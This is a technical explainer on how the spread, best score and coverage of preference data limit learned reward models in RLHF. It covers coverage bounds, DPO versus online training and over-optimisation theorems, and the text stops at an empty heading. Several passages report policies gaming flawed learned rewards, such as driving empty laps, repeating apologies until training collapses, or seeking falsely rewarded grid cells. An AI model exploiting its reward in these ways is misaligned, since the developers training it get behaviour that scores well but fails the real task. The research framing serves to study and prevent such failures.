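# How the spread and the best score of the training data limit a learned reward model

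## How a reward model is learned from recorded behaviour

A reward model is a function, almost always a neural network, that takes a piece of behaviour and returns a number for how good it is. The behaviour may be a few seconds of a simulated robot running, or a chatbot's answer to a question. Engineers train reward models when they cannot write a goal down as a formula but people can still tell a better attempt from a worse one. They collect many of these human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then train a second system, the policy, to produce behaviour that the reward model scores as highly as possible. This procedure, which was used to train ChatGPT, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

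The judges can assess only behaviour that an agent or language model produced. If every recorded attempt was clumsy, or every attempt approached the task the same way, they had nothing else to compare. Researchers disagree about how much this limits the reward model and the policy later trained with it.

### From recordings to a trained policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the procedure up to deep neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robot tasks. A policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The program cuts short segments from the trajectories and pairs them. A person watches video clips of the two segments in a pair, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the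 pair is left out of the data. A network then fits a reward to all the comparisons so far. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) adjusts the policy to collect more of that reward, and the adjusted policy produces the next clips. These processes run at the same time. The human contractors spent at most about five hours on a task and judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

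In that loop, the policy being trained is also the data-generating policy, the one whose behaviour the judges compare, so the recordings improve as it does. Many later projects fit the reward model once, to a fixed collection of recordings. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) did this in *Motif* for NetHack, a dungeon game. They trained an ordinary agent for a billion steps to raise its game score, saved 100 episodes every 100 million steps, and repeated this for ten random seeds, so the collection ranges from beginner's play to that of the finished agent. A language model, Llama 2, replaced the human judge and compared pairs of the short text messages that the game displays. The researchers then trained a new agent on the resulting reward without updating the reward model further. They assume nothing about how well the recorded policies played, but their method depends heavily on the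 assumption that the recordings provide "sufficient coverage".

For language models, a trajectory is one response to a prompt. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. Engineers first fine-tune a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model, which is usually a copy of a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Finally, they train the instruction-following model to increase that number, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe that later work followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The comparisons may again come from a person or another language model. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human labels are noisy but have little bias,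 while machine labels are consistent but have systematic biases that can appear in the trained policy.

### What a comparison teaches

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

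Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. For trajectories, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at its steps, and the probability is calculated the same way.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the judge chose A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the judge chose B. Each training step pushes the two scores apart if the judge chose A and together if the judge chose B. The size of the push is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the option the judge did not choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. When the judge calls a tie, Christiano et al. and Klissarov et al. split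 the label evenly between the two options, so the loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

If judges pick A over B in 73 of every 100 repetitions, the loss is lowest when A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. The size of the gap therefore depends on how often judges disagree. If every judge picks A every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the data rank A above B but don't determine how far apart they are. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the predicted probability at a gap of 1 from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

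The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons don't determine the absolute level. If judges compared A with B and C with D, but never compared items across the two pairs, adding 100 to the scores of both C and D changes no prediction about any recorded comparison. The loss is therefore the same whether C scores far above A or far below it. The loss determines the relative scores of two items only if a chain of comparisons connects them. In language-model training, each comparison is normally between responses to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't determine how a response to one prompt ranks against a response to another.

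Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer in a comparison is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The model can still learn from such a pair, but it learns a difference between two bad answers.

The loss does not constrain the score of behaviour that appears in no comparison. The network still returns a score for it, because the network is a smooth function of features that new behaviour shares with old. That score may well be right, but it is an extrapolation. The choice of data-generating policies therefore determines which differences the judges measure and which the network extrapolates.

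### Spread, ceiling and coverage

People call a dataset "diverse" or "good" in several senses that are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a robot carries parcels across a warehouse by a north aisle or a south aisle. Its return, the total true reward of a trajectory, is the number of parcels it delivers in an hour. The most it can deliver is 100, by using the south aisle. The dataset contains five trajectories.

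| Trajectory | Aisle | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | north | 0 |
| 2 | north | 20 |
| 3 | north | 40 |
| 4 | north | 60 |
| 5 | south | 40 |

Spread is how widely the returns vary, here from 0 to 60. The ceiling is the highest return in the dataset, here 60. Coverage is how much probability the dataset gives to the behaviour that a later policy will produce, so it depends on that policy as well as on the data. Theorists measure it with a coverage coefficient, which compares the dataset's distribution with the policy's. Four of the five recordings go north, so a policy that stays in the north aisle and delivers 50 parcels is fairly well covered. If a policy turns south, only one recording is close to its behaviour, and that recording is mediocre.

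Deleting trajectory 5 leaves the spread and the highest return unchanged but removes all coverage of the south aisle. Deleting trajectory 4 lowers the highest return to 40 but keeps both aisles in the data. Deleting trajectory 1 narrows the spread to between 20 and 60 without changing the highest return. Trajectories 3 and 5 have the same return, so a histogram of returns would make one of them look redundant, but comparing them links scores in the south aisle to scores in the north. The dataset contains no excellent hour, so a reward model fitted to it has no recorded comparison between 60 parcels and 100.

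Training data can also have a very high best score and almost no spread. Five hours of recorded expert behaviour with returns between 95 and 100, for example, contain no failures for the model to learn from.

### Accuracy on pairs and the return of the policy

A reward model can be evaluated by its pairwise accuracy or by the true return of the downstream policy, which is trained to maximise the learned reward. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the model orders correctly. Most benchmarks report accuracy because it requires no policy training, but the purpose of learning a reward model is to get a policy with a high true return.

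If longer drives always went with more parcels delivered in the warehouse recordings, a reward model that had in effect learned to score distance would still order all nine untied pairs correctly. A policy trained on that model may then drive laps of an empty aisle and deliver nothing while the learned reward keeps rising. This stage of training is called over-optimisation.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define a reward model's accuracy relative to a distribution over pairs of responses, so it can change with the distribution. They fitted reward models to different mixtures of on-policy data (responses from the language model they were about to train) and off-policy data (responses from other models, taken from the public UltraFeedback dataset). They used a strong existing reward model in place of the true reward. They also built an artificial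 reward model that kept the true order of all responses but squeezed the scores together. Reward variance in the table is the variance of the learned reward over the initial policy's own responses, after the researchers had put all the models on a common scale. It differs from spread, which describes the true returns in a dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
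|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to on-policy pairs only | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Fitted to an even mixture | 0.640 | 0.758 | 0.555 |
| Fitted to off-policy pairs only | 0.587 | 0.762 | 0.314 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.111 |

On UltraFeedback, the reward model fitted to off-policy pairs scores 13 points higher than the one fitted to on-policy pairs. But on the policy's own responses, the off-policy model is right only 58.7 per cent of the time, not far above chance. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind train policies poorly, and that the true reward tends to fall while the learned reward rises. The off-policy model fails because its training pairs don't adequately cover the responses the policy gives, so coverage matters when choosing which behaviour to record.

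The squeezed model fails because its scores are too close together, which has little to do with missing data. Policy-gradient training, the usual reinforcement learning method here, raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's other responses. When all the probable responses score nearly the same, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound that grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the bound. In their experiment, the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones over six passes through the prompts. This result shows slower improvement under a fixed training budget. They stress that accuracy still matters, since inaccurate models stop helping sooner in long training runs.

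Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how loosely a reward model's accuracy is connected to the policy's results in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, treated each in turn as the true reward, and trained policies against the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, where the reward model only picks the best of several finished responses, and 0.61 for PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy could still yield quite different policies. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test pairs set a high-ranking response against a middling one, which makes sense because a strongly trained policy ends up producing responses in that range. Testing on responses from the policy's own starting model did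 not reliably improve the prediction, which seems at odds with the table above. This may be partly because these ten models differed in label noise, whereas the reward models of Razin and colleagues differed in whose responses they had been fitted to.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a reward model's benchmark score is strongly linked to its results in best-of-n sampling, but is a weaker guarantee of good results in reinforcement learning. On this benchmark, the reward model usually has to find the one correct response among four. In reinforcement learning, the policy could do markedly worse when the reward model came from a different family of language models, whatever its benchmark score. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that language models did best with moderately accurate reward models in tests on the relevance, factuality and completeness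 of text. That is hard to generalise from three tasks, but it also suggests that a more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy.

### Learned rewards in 2026

Language-model training no longer relies on learned reward models alone. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer automatically, and Lambert describes large reinforcement-learning stages that use such checks. Developers still use preference-based reward models for qualities that no program can verify, such as tone and helpfulness, and some recipes, including DeepSeek R1's, combine the two methods in a final stage. Written rubrics fall between the two methods. A rubric lists criteria for a particular prompt, and a language model grades each response against them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds two further uses for reward models: selecting data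 for fine-tuning and ranking candidate answers when a model is already in service. An automatic check applies to any answer, including one that nobody has produced before, whereas a reward model fitted to comparisons has to extrapolate to score such an answer, and researchers hold three views of what limits it.

One view is that narrow coverage is the limit, because the learned reward becomes unreliable where there is little recorded behaviour, and training will move the policy into those areas. Another is that missing top-quality examples are the limit, because a model trained only on comparisons between poor and mediocre attempts cannot distinguish good attempts from excellent ones. The third is that correct ordering is enough, because a model that ranks its examples correctly has learned which changes improve behaviour, and a policy can keep making those changes until it surpasses the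 best example in the data.

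## The view that narrow data is the main limit

A reward model's training loss is an average over recorded behaviour, so a mistake raises the loss more when it concerns behaviour that is common in the data. Training tends to correct an overrated response if judges have compared many similar ones, but where the recordings are sparse, the same error barely raises the loss and can survive until a policy exploits it. People who hold this view therefore care less about how good the best recording is than about whether the recordings include the kinds of behaviour the policy will try.

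### How thin data magnifies an error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, turn this argument into a bound. Let e be the reward model's error on a response, meaning the learned score minus the true one. Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses in the comparison data, and P the distribution that the new policy produces. For each response, w = P/D is its probability under the policy divided by its probability in the data. An average over the policy's responses is then a weighted average over the data:

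E_P[e] = E_D[w · e].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

|E_D[w · e]| ≤ √E_D[w²] × √E_D[e²].

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the data. The other factor depends only on how the policy differs from the data. The usual measure of that difference is the chi-square divergence χ², the average of (w − 1)² over the data, which is zero when the two distributions match. Since w always averages to 1 over the data, expanding the square gives χ² = E_D[w²] − 1. Therefore

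|average reward error under the policy| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error on the data).

The factor √(1 + χ²) is a coverage coefficient. Suppose responses come in three types and the policy has learned to favour the type rarest in the data.

| Response type | Share of the data | Share under the policy | Ratio w | Data share × w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Less common | 0.09 | 0.40 | 4.44 | 1.78 |
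| Rare | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50.00 | 25.00 |

The last column adds up to 26.79, and the square root of that sum gives a factor of about 5.2. Nearly all of the sum comes from the rare type. If the data had contained equal shares of the three types, the same policy would give a factor of only 1.1.

If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on the data, on a scale from 0 to 1, its average error under this policy could be as large as 0.26 with the skewed data but no more than 0.06 with the equal shares. The error reaches 0.26 when the model is almost exact on the common type and overrates the less common type by 0.04 and the rare type by 0.48. A held-out test drawn from the same data would hardly show the problem, because only one response in a hundred is of the rare type.

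The factor also changes during training. It starts at exactly 1 if the data came from the policy's own starting point, rises to 2.3 when the policy has moved to shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and reaches 5.2 at the shares in the table. More comparisons from the same skewed source can still help by reducing the error on the data, but the mean squared error would have to be about 21 times smaller to make up for the difference between 5.2 and 1.1.

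If the data contain no responses of the rare type, the calculation divides by zero and the factor is infinite. A reward model could then be perfect on everything in the data and as wrong as the reward scale allows about half of what the policy produces. Its average error could be as high as 0.5 (an error of 1 on half the responses), and nothing in the data guarantees a smaller one.

The bound has some weaknesses in practice. Calculating it requires the error against the true reward, which, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, pairwise labels usually do not reveal. It is an upper limit, so the error can be small even when the factor is large. And because it limits only the average error, it does not show whether the mistakes fall among the top responses, where they could decide which policy wins.

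Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into prompt shift and policy shift. Prompt shift measures the difference between the prompts that judges saw and those the policy will face. Policy shift measures the difference between the recorded responses and the policy's responses to the same prompt, at the prompt where that difference is largest. The full coefficient is at most the product of the two. If 80 per cent of the labelled prompts were conversation and 20 per cent were programming, but users send equal numbers of each, the prompt shift is 1.25. Multiplying this by the 5.2 from the table gives an upper limit of about 6.5 for the full coefficient.

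Separating prompt shift from policy shift is useful because they have different remedies. Engineers can reduce prompt shift by labelling prompts closer to those users send, and policy shift by labelling comparisons between responses closer to those the policy now gives. The paper is theoretical and gives no rule for how many labels to collect for either.

### Global and partial coverage

The coverage a policy needs also depends on how engineers use the comparisons. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training a language model on the same fixed set of preferences. The online method is ordinary RLHF with a separate reward model. It is online because the policy keeps generating new responses, although the judges' comparisons stay fixed. The offline method has no separate reward model. Its best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO),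 adjusts the policy to make the preferred response in each recorded pair more probable relative to the other.

Both methods are designed to achieve a high true reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. In this analysis, the reference policy also generated the recorded responses.

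Song and colleagues define global coverage as a single constant C such that no policy gives any response more than C times the probability the reference gives it, so the reference must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. Partial coverage requires such a constant only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. They prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, whereas partial coverage is enough for the online method if the learned reward is bounded.

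In a numerical version of their counterexample for DPO, the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third response, C. A and B both have a true reward of zero, and β is 1, so the best policy is the reference itself. DPO's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. If this reward is too low by 0.1 for both A and B, the policy gives each a probability of 0.5 × exp(−0.1), or 0.452, which leaves 0.095 for C. The recorded comparisons don't reveal the error, because it is the same for A and B and cancels in the difference. But since the reference never gives C, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

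The online method avoids this failure because it computes the penalty on responses the policy has just generated. If the policy starts to produce C, the penalty exceeds any finite reward C could earn. Song and colleagues show that, if learned rewards stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. The policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to the partial-coverage constant times the root-mean-square reward error on the data. DPO has the same kind of guarantee, but with the global-coverage constant, which is at least as large.

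The penalty doesn't guarantee good coverage, though, because a KL divergence is an average of logarithms. A policy can give 10 per cent of its probability to a response that the reference gives once in 220,000 attempts, a ratio of 22,000, and still have a KL divergence of only about 0.9. Song and colleagues point out that the error can grow exponentially in this way, so they have to assume that the partial-coverage constant is reasonably small.

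They also tested a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy and needs no new judgements. In summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. With a model half that size, the win rate rose from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent. These gains fit the coverage argument, since the comparisons were the same and the policy stayed closer to the responses they covered. HyPO still did worse than the full online method, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better, an effect their theory doesn't capture.

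### Large margins and connected comparisons

Coverage coefficients of this kind treat the data as a collection of individual responses, but a reward model learns from pairs. A dataset can therefore include every response and still lack the comparisons that link their scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a quantity called connectivity that can be used to detect this problem.

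Connectivity is the smallest value that a certain ratio takes for any two scoring functions the reward model could learn. The numerator is the two functions' squared disagreement about the difference in score between two responses, averaged over the pairs that judges compared. The denominator is the variance of the functions' disagreement over the test responses to the same prompt. When connectivity is close to zero, two functions can fit the recorded comparisons almost equally well and yet score the test responses differently, so the data can't show which one is right.

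For four responses whose scores can vary independently, connectivity under this definition is 0 when judges compare only A with B and C with D. It rises to 0.78 when they also compare B with C and divide the comparisons equally among the three pairs, and to 2.67 when they spread the same total number of comparisons evenly over all six possible pairs. Pukdee and colleagues derive a limit on the estimation error that is inversely proportional to connectivity, so the limit is about 3.4 times lower with six pairs than with three.

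The other quantity in their analysis is the margin, the gap between the true scores of two responses. A reward model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap. For any threshold k, their lower bound on accuracy is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least k, minus a penalty proportional to 1/(k² × connectivity). Doubling the connectivity halves the penalty, and doubling k cuts it to a quarter, although fewer pairs may then reach the threshold.

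In synthetic tests with 16 items and a small neural network, Pukdee and colleagues kept the true scores fixed and varied how they sampled the losing response in each comparison. Connectivity fell when they drew it almost entirely from very bad or very good responses. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the sampling to maximize connectivity improved accuracy when the margins were large, but made little difference when they were too small for the network to learn the order anyway.

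They also measured both quantities on four public preference datasets. They took 10,000 pairs from each dataset and used them to fit a linear reward model to the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights frozen. They tested all four reward models on pairs relabelled by another reward model from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instruction-following responses. The table shows the margins of the learned rewards and the connectivity relative to the UltraFeedback test pairs.

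| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2 |

SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, has the smallest margins but beats HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF by about four points. Those two datasets focus on safety and have much lower connectivity to the general-purpose test pairs. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and it performs best. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both connectivity and large margins to generalise well.

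The table is fairly weak evidence for the exact relationship, because it has only four rows and the UltraFeedback model has the advantage of a test drawn from its own distribution. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly smaller margins, yet its accuracy is no lower (the 0.8-point difference is close to the noise between runs). The table does show fairly clearly that a dataset can have good margins and still suit the test poorly. That is a practical point in favour of the coverage view, because engineers can compute connectivity before they train any policy.

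### Better recordings and worse retrained agents

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that directly tested the consequences for policies. It started from the loop of Christiano and colleagues, in which the policy being trained, called the sampler, also supplies the behaviour for comparison. Most previous work had judged a learned reward by how well the sampler performed. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward model, trained a new agent on it from a random start, and measured the new agent's true return. They reasoned that a reward model that can't train a new agent hasn't captured the task, even if the sampler behaves well.

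Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends on its forward speed and how much effort it uses. A program judged pairs of 50-step segments, choosing between them with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model under the true reward. Each run collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the sampler's total training budget from 1 million to 8 million steps, so it trained for roughly 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. At each budget, they did ten reward-learning runs and trained five new agents on each frozen reward, for a total of 50 retrained agents per budget.

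Samplers trained for longer achieved higher returns, but the retrained agents' true returns fell as the sampler's training increased. In example datasets, the segments from an 8-million-step run were concentrated at high returns, while those from a 1-million-step run were spread much more evenly over the range.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model had overfitted to good running. Its training data included little of the transition from bad running to good, so it gave poor guidance to an agent that started with random movements. The bound of Tang and colleagues covers this case, since w is large wherever the policy often does something that is rare in the data, whether that behaviour is better or worse than the recordings. The sampler didn't have this problem because it ran badly early on, when the reward model was being fitted to that behaviour. Discarding low-scoring recordings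 by hand could leave a similar gap in the data.

The result counts against the view that better examples produce a better reward model. The samplers with larger budgets performed better, so the best scores in their data were probably higher too, but the retrained agents still did poorly. However, the budget changed both the best runs and the share of poor ones, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding excellent runs while keeping the poor ones.

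The second test used a 20-by-20 grid, divided by a wall with a narrow doorway into an outside room and an inside room. The agent earned reward by staying in the inside room. The sampler soon learned to do this, so the data contained few visits to the outside room and hardly constrained the learned reward there. In some runs the network gave a few outside cells a higher reward than anything in the data. A new agent that maximised this learned reward would go to those cells and stay there.

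With a single reward network, some retrained agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and ended with a return near zero. The researchers then trained an ensemble of five networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and used the average of their normalised outputs as the reward. With the ensemble, every retrained agent did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' performance hardly changed. The five networks were trained on almost the same data but made different errors about the outside room. If one network gives an unvisited cell a reward of 20 and the other four give it zero, the average is 4, which may no longer be enough to make the agent go through the doorway.

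This second result only partly supports the coverage view. The false rewards appeared where the data were thin, as the view predicts. But the ensemble stopped them without any added recordings from the outside room, so the failure came partly from narrow data and partly from the design of the reward model.

McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that the true rewards they used were very simple, and in HalfCheetah close to a linear function of the network's inputs. They offer overfitting as a hypothesis but didn't test it separately. They also didn't find the effect of the sampler's budget in a small grid world. Beyond 400,000 steps, the learned reward drifted further from the true one by a standard measure of distance, but retrained agents did no worse. They think a sampler in such a simple world either solves the task or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline. They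 also warn that the remedies that worked in their experiments, ensembles and less training of the sampler, may not work at a larger scale.

### Whether worst-case bounds are too pessimistic

Critics of this view can object that the bounds ignore how neural networks generalise. A coverage coefficient built from probability ratios treats every response as separate, so a response missing from the data counts as completely unknown, however closely it resembles one that is present. This is too strict for language models. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) just 10 per cent more probable than the data-generating policy did, the probability ratio for the whole response is about 190 million, yet the text may be ordinary and easy for the reward model to judge.

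Song and colleagues ran a small experiment that supports the objection. They described each of 100 artificial responses by 16 numbers, made the true reward a linear function of those numbers, and collected comparisons among only 50 of the responses. The best response was not among those 50, so its ratio was infinite. Both DPO and the online method still raised its probability, because the 50 responses together varied along all 16 dimensions. In another test, the responses shared no features and half were missing from the data. DPO raised the average probability of the missing responses even though the data contained no information about which of them were good.

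Theorists have responded by changing the measure. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a generalised coverage coefficient, which measures how much larger a reward function's squared error can be on the target policy's responses than on the recorded ones. This coefficient depends on which reward functions the model can represent, so it can be finite even when the probability ratio is infinite.

Suppose, for instance, that the true and learned scores both increase linearly with the number of correct steps in a solution. Half the solutions in the data have no correct steps and half have one, while the target policy always produces two. If the learned slope is wrong, the error on the policy's solutions is three times the root-mean-square error on the data, with both errors measured from the dataset's average. The original formula makes this factor infinite.

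The smaller factor depends on assuming that the score is linear in the number of steps, and solutions with zero or one step can't confirm that this holds at two. In the two-room grid, the network received each cell as a separate input, so the cells it had seen shared no features with those it hadn't, and we would expect poor generalisation if the objection is right. HalfCheetah is harder for the critics to explain. There the network received continuous measurements of the robot's movement, and a linear function of them would have been close to the true reward everywhere, but the network apparently learned a different function, which it was flexible enough to do.

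Measurements on language models fall between these cases. The reward model that Pukdee and colleagues fitted to HH-RLHF was right on 74 per cent of the UltraFeedback pairs. That was eight points below the one fitted to UltraFeedback, but far better than a ratio-based bound could guarantee for two such different collections. The off-policy reward model of Razin and colleagues lost about twice as many points between its accuracy on responses like its training data and its accuracy on those of the policy it was meant to train. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a reward model is uninformative outside its training data, but not the weaker claim that narrow data can make it unreliable for a particular policy. How unreliable it is depends on whether the training comparisons vary along the features that distinguish that policy's responses from one another, which can't be determined by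 counting the responses in the dataset or the models that wrote them.

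## The view that the best examples set the limit

A policy trained to maximise a learned reward produces more and more of the responses that the reward model scores highest. After enough training, it rarely produces low-scoring responses, so their exact scores stop mattering. The top scores still matter, so people who hold this view would add examples better than the current best before widening the data's coverage.

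Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the fullest argument for this view in *Chasing the Tail* (2025). They trace over-optimisation mainly to reward models that can't tell excellent responses from merely great ones, and they support this with a theorem and training experiments.

### Why optimisation favours the top of the scale

The theorem starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives to response y, r(y) the learned reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

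π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means that a constant rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small β allows the policy to move further, so 1/β measures how strongly training optimises the reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1/β is 10, a response with a score of 1 gains a factor of e^1, or 2.7, over a response with a score of 0.9. It gains a factor of e^5, or 148, over one with a score of 0.5.

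Zhang and colleagues write r* for the true reward and f for the function that turns it into the learned reward, so r = f(r*). For a perfect reward model, f changes nothing. Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of the reference policy's responses to each prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response's true reward is then its percentile, so a response at 0.9 is better than 90 per cent of the reference policy's responses. The theorem also assumes that the learned rewards have the same even distribution, so f can change how responses rank without changing the overall distribution of rewards.

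Under these assumptions, the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference is

KL = [(1/β − 1)e^(1/β) + 1] / (e^(1/β) − 1) − ln β − ln(e^(1/β) − 1).

The function f doesn't appear in this formula, so a good reward model and a bad one move the policy equally far from the reference. The difference between them is in the win rate, the probability that the policy's response is truly better than a random response from the reference:

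win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

Here u is a learned reward, and f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the responses that receive it. The formula averages the true rewards, weighting each by e^(u/β), and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. When 1/β is 10, the top tenth of the learned rewards gets 63 per cent of the weight and the bottom half gets 0.7 per cent.

At that setting the KL divergence is 9.000 + 2.303 − 10.000, or about 1.3. A perfect reward model gives an expected win rate of 0.900. If the model reverses the top half, so that the best response scores 0.5 and the median response scores 1, the win rate is 0.595, not far above the 0.5 of an untrained policy. If it reverses the bottom half instead, the win rate is 0.898, which is 0.002 lower than with a perfect model. The table applies the same formula to some other errors and to stronger optimisation.

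| Error in the reward model | 1/β = 10 (KL 1.3) | 1/β = 30 (KL 2.4) | 1/β = 100 (KL 3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.967 | 0.990 |
| Bottom half reversed | 0.898 | 0.967 | 0.990 |
| Bottom nine tenths reversed | 0.642 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
| Top half reversed | 0.595 | 0.533 | 0.510 |
| Top tenth reversed | 0.890 | 0.925 | 0.910 |
| Best and worst hundredths exchanged | 0.806 | 0.710 | 0.364 |

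The third row supports the view most strongly. A reward model that ranks the bottom nine tenths of responses in exactly the wrong order can still train a nearly perfect policy if it ranks the top tenth correctly and training goes far enough. It does badly at 1/β = 10, so ranking only the top tenth correctly isn't enough under mild optimisation. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the result is close to the best possible once the model ranks about the top 40 per cent correctly.

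With the top half reversed, the win rate rises to about 0.63 when 1/β is near 5, then falls back towards 0.5. The learned reward increases throughout, so this is over-optimisation.

But the damage is limited when the reward model misranks only the very best responses. As optimisation gets stronger, the policy concentrates on responses with a learned reward of 1, and the win rate approaches their true reward, f⁻¹(1). If only the top tenth is reversed, that true reward is 0.9. The win rate is 0.890 at 1/β = 10, passes 0.9 at about 11.5, peaks near 0.925, and then declines towards 0.9 without dropping below it. Reversing the top tenth therefore lowers the policy's win rate by at most 0.1, so this kind of error can't explain a policy that ends up writing plainly bad responses.

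In the last row, the reward model scores 98 per cent of the responses perfectly but swaps the scores of the best 1 per cent and the worst 1 per cent. Under strong optimisation, the policy mostly gives terrible responses, and its win rate falls to 0.364. The exponential weight depends on the learned reward, so the responses the model scores as excellent matter most, whether or not they are good. If some of them are bad, engineers need comparisons in which the bad ones lose, and adding better examples may not supply those comparisons.

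*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) takes this second reading of the same exponential formula. Process reward models score each step in a chain of reasoning. If a flawed step gets a falsely high score, training can make that step disproportionately probable, so the paper recommends reducing such false positives.

### What the theorem leaves out

Because the learned reward is a function f of the true reward alone, two equally good responses must get the same score. Real reward models also respond to features unrelated to quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept producing apologies until training collapsed. No choice of f can represent this error, because adding an apology changes the score without changing the answer's quality.

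The theorem assumes that learned rewards stay evenly distributed from 0 to 1, which excludes another kind of failure. Suppose the reference policy gives a strange response once in a million attempts, no judge has seen one like it, and the network extrapolates its score to 3. At 1/β = 10, training multiplies its probability by e^20, or about 485 million, relative to a response with a score of 1. The trained policy would then give the strange response almost every time. The coverage view is mainly about errors of this kind.

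The same assumption excludes reward models with the right order but the wrong scale, such as the squeezed model of Razin and colleagues. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, so at β = 0.1 a perfectly ordered model with halved scores would give a win rate of 0.807 instead of 0.900.

Theorem 1 also doesn't involve training data. It shows how much harm errors do depending on where they occur, but not that a shortage of excellent examples causes errors among excellent responses. A network might order those responses correctly by extrapolating from mediocre ones, and weak pairs have improved strong models in some experiments. The ceiling view therefore needs separate evidence that reward models get worse near the top and that better examples make them more reliable there.

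### Reliability at high scores

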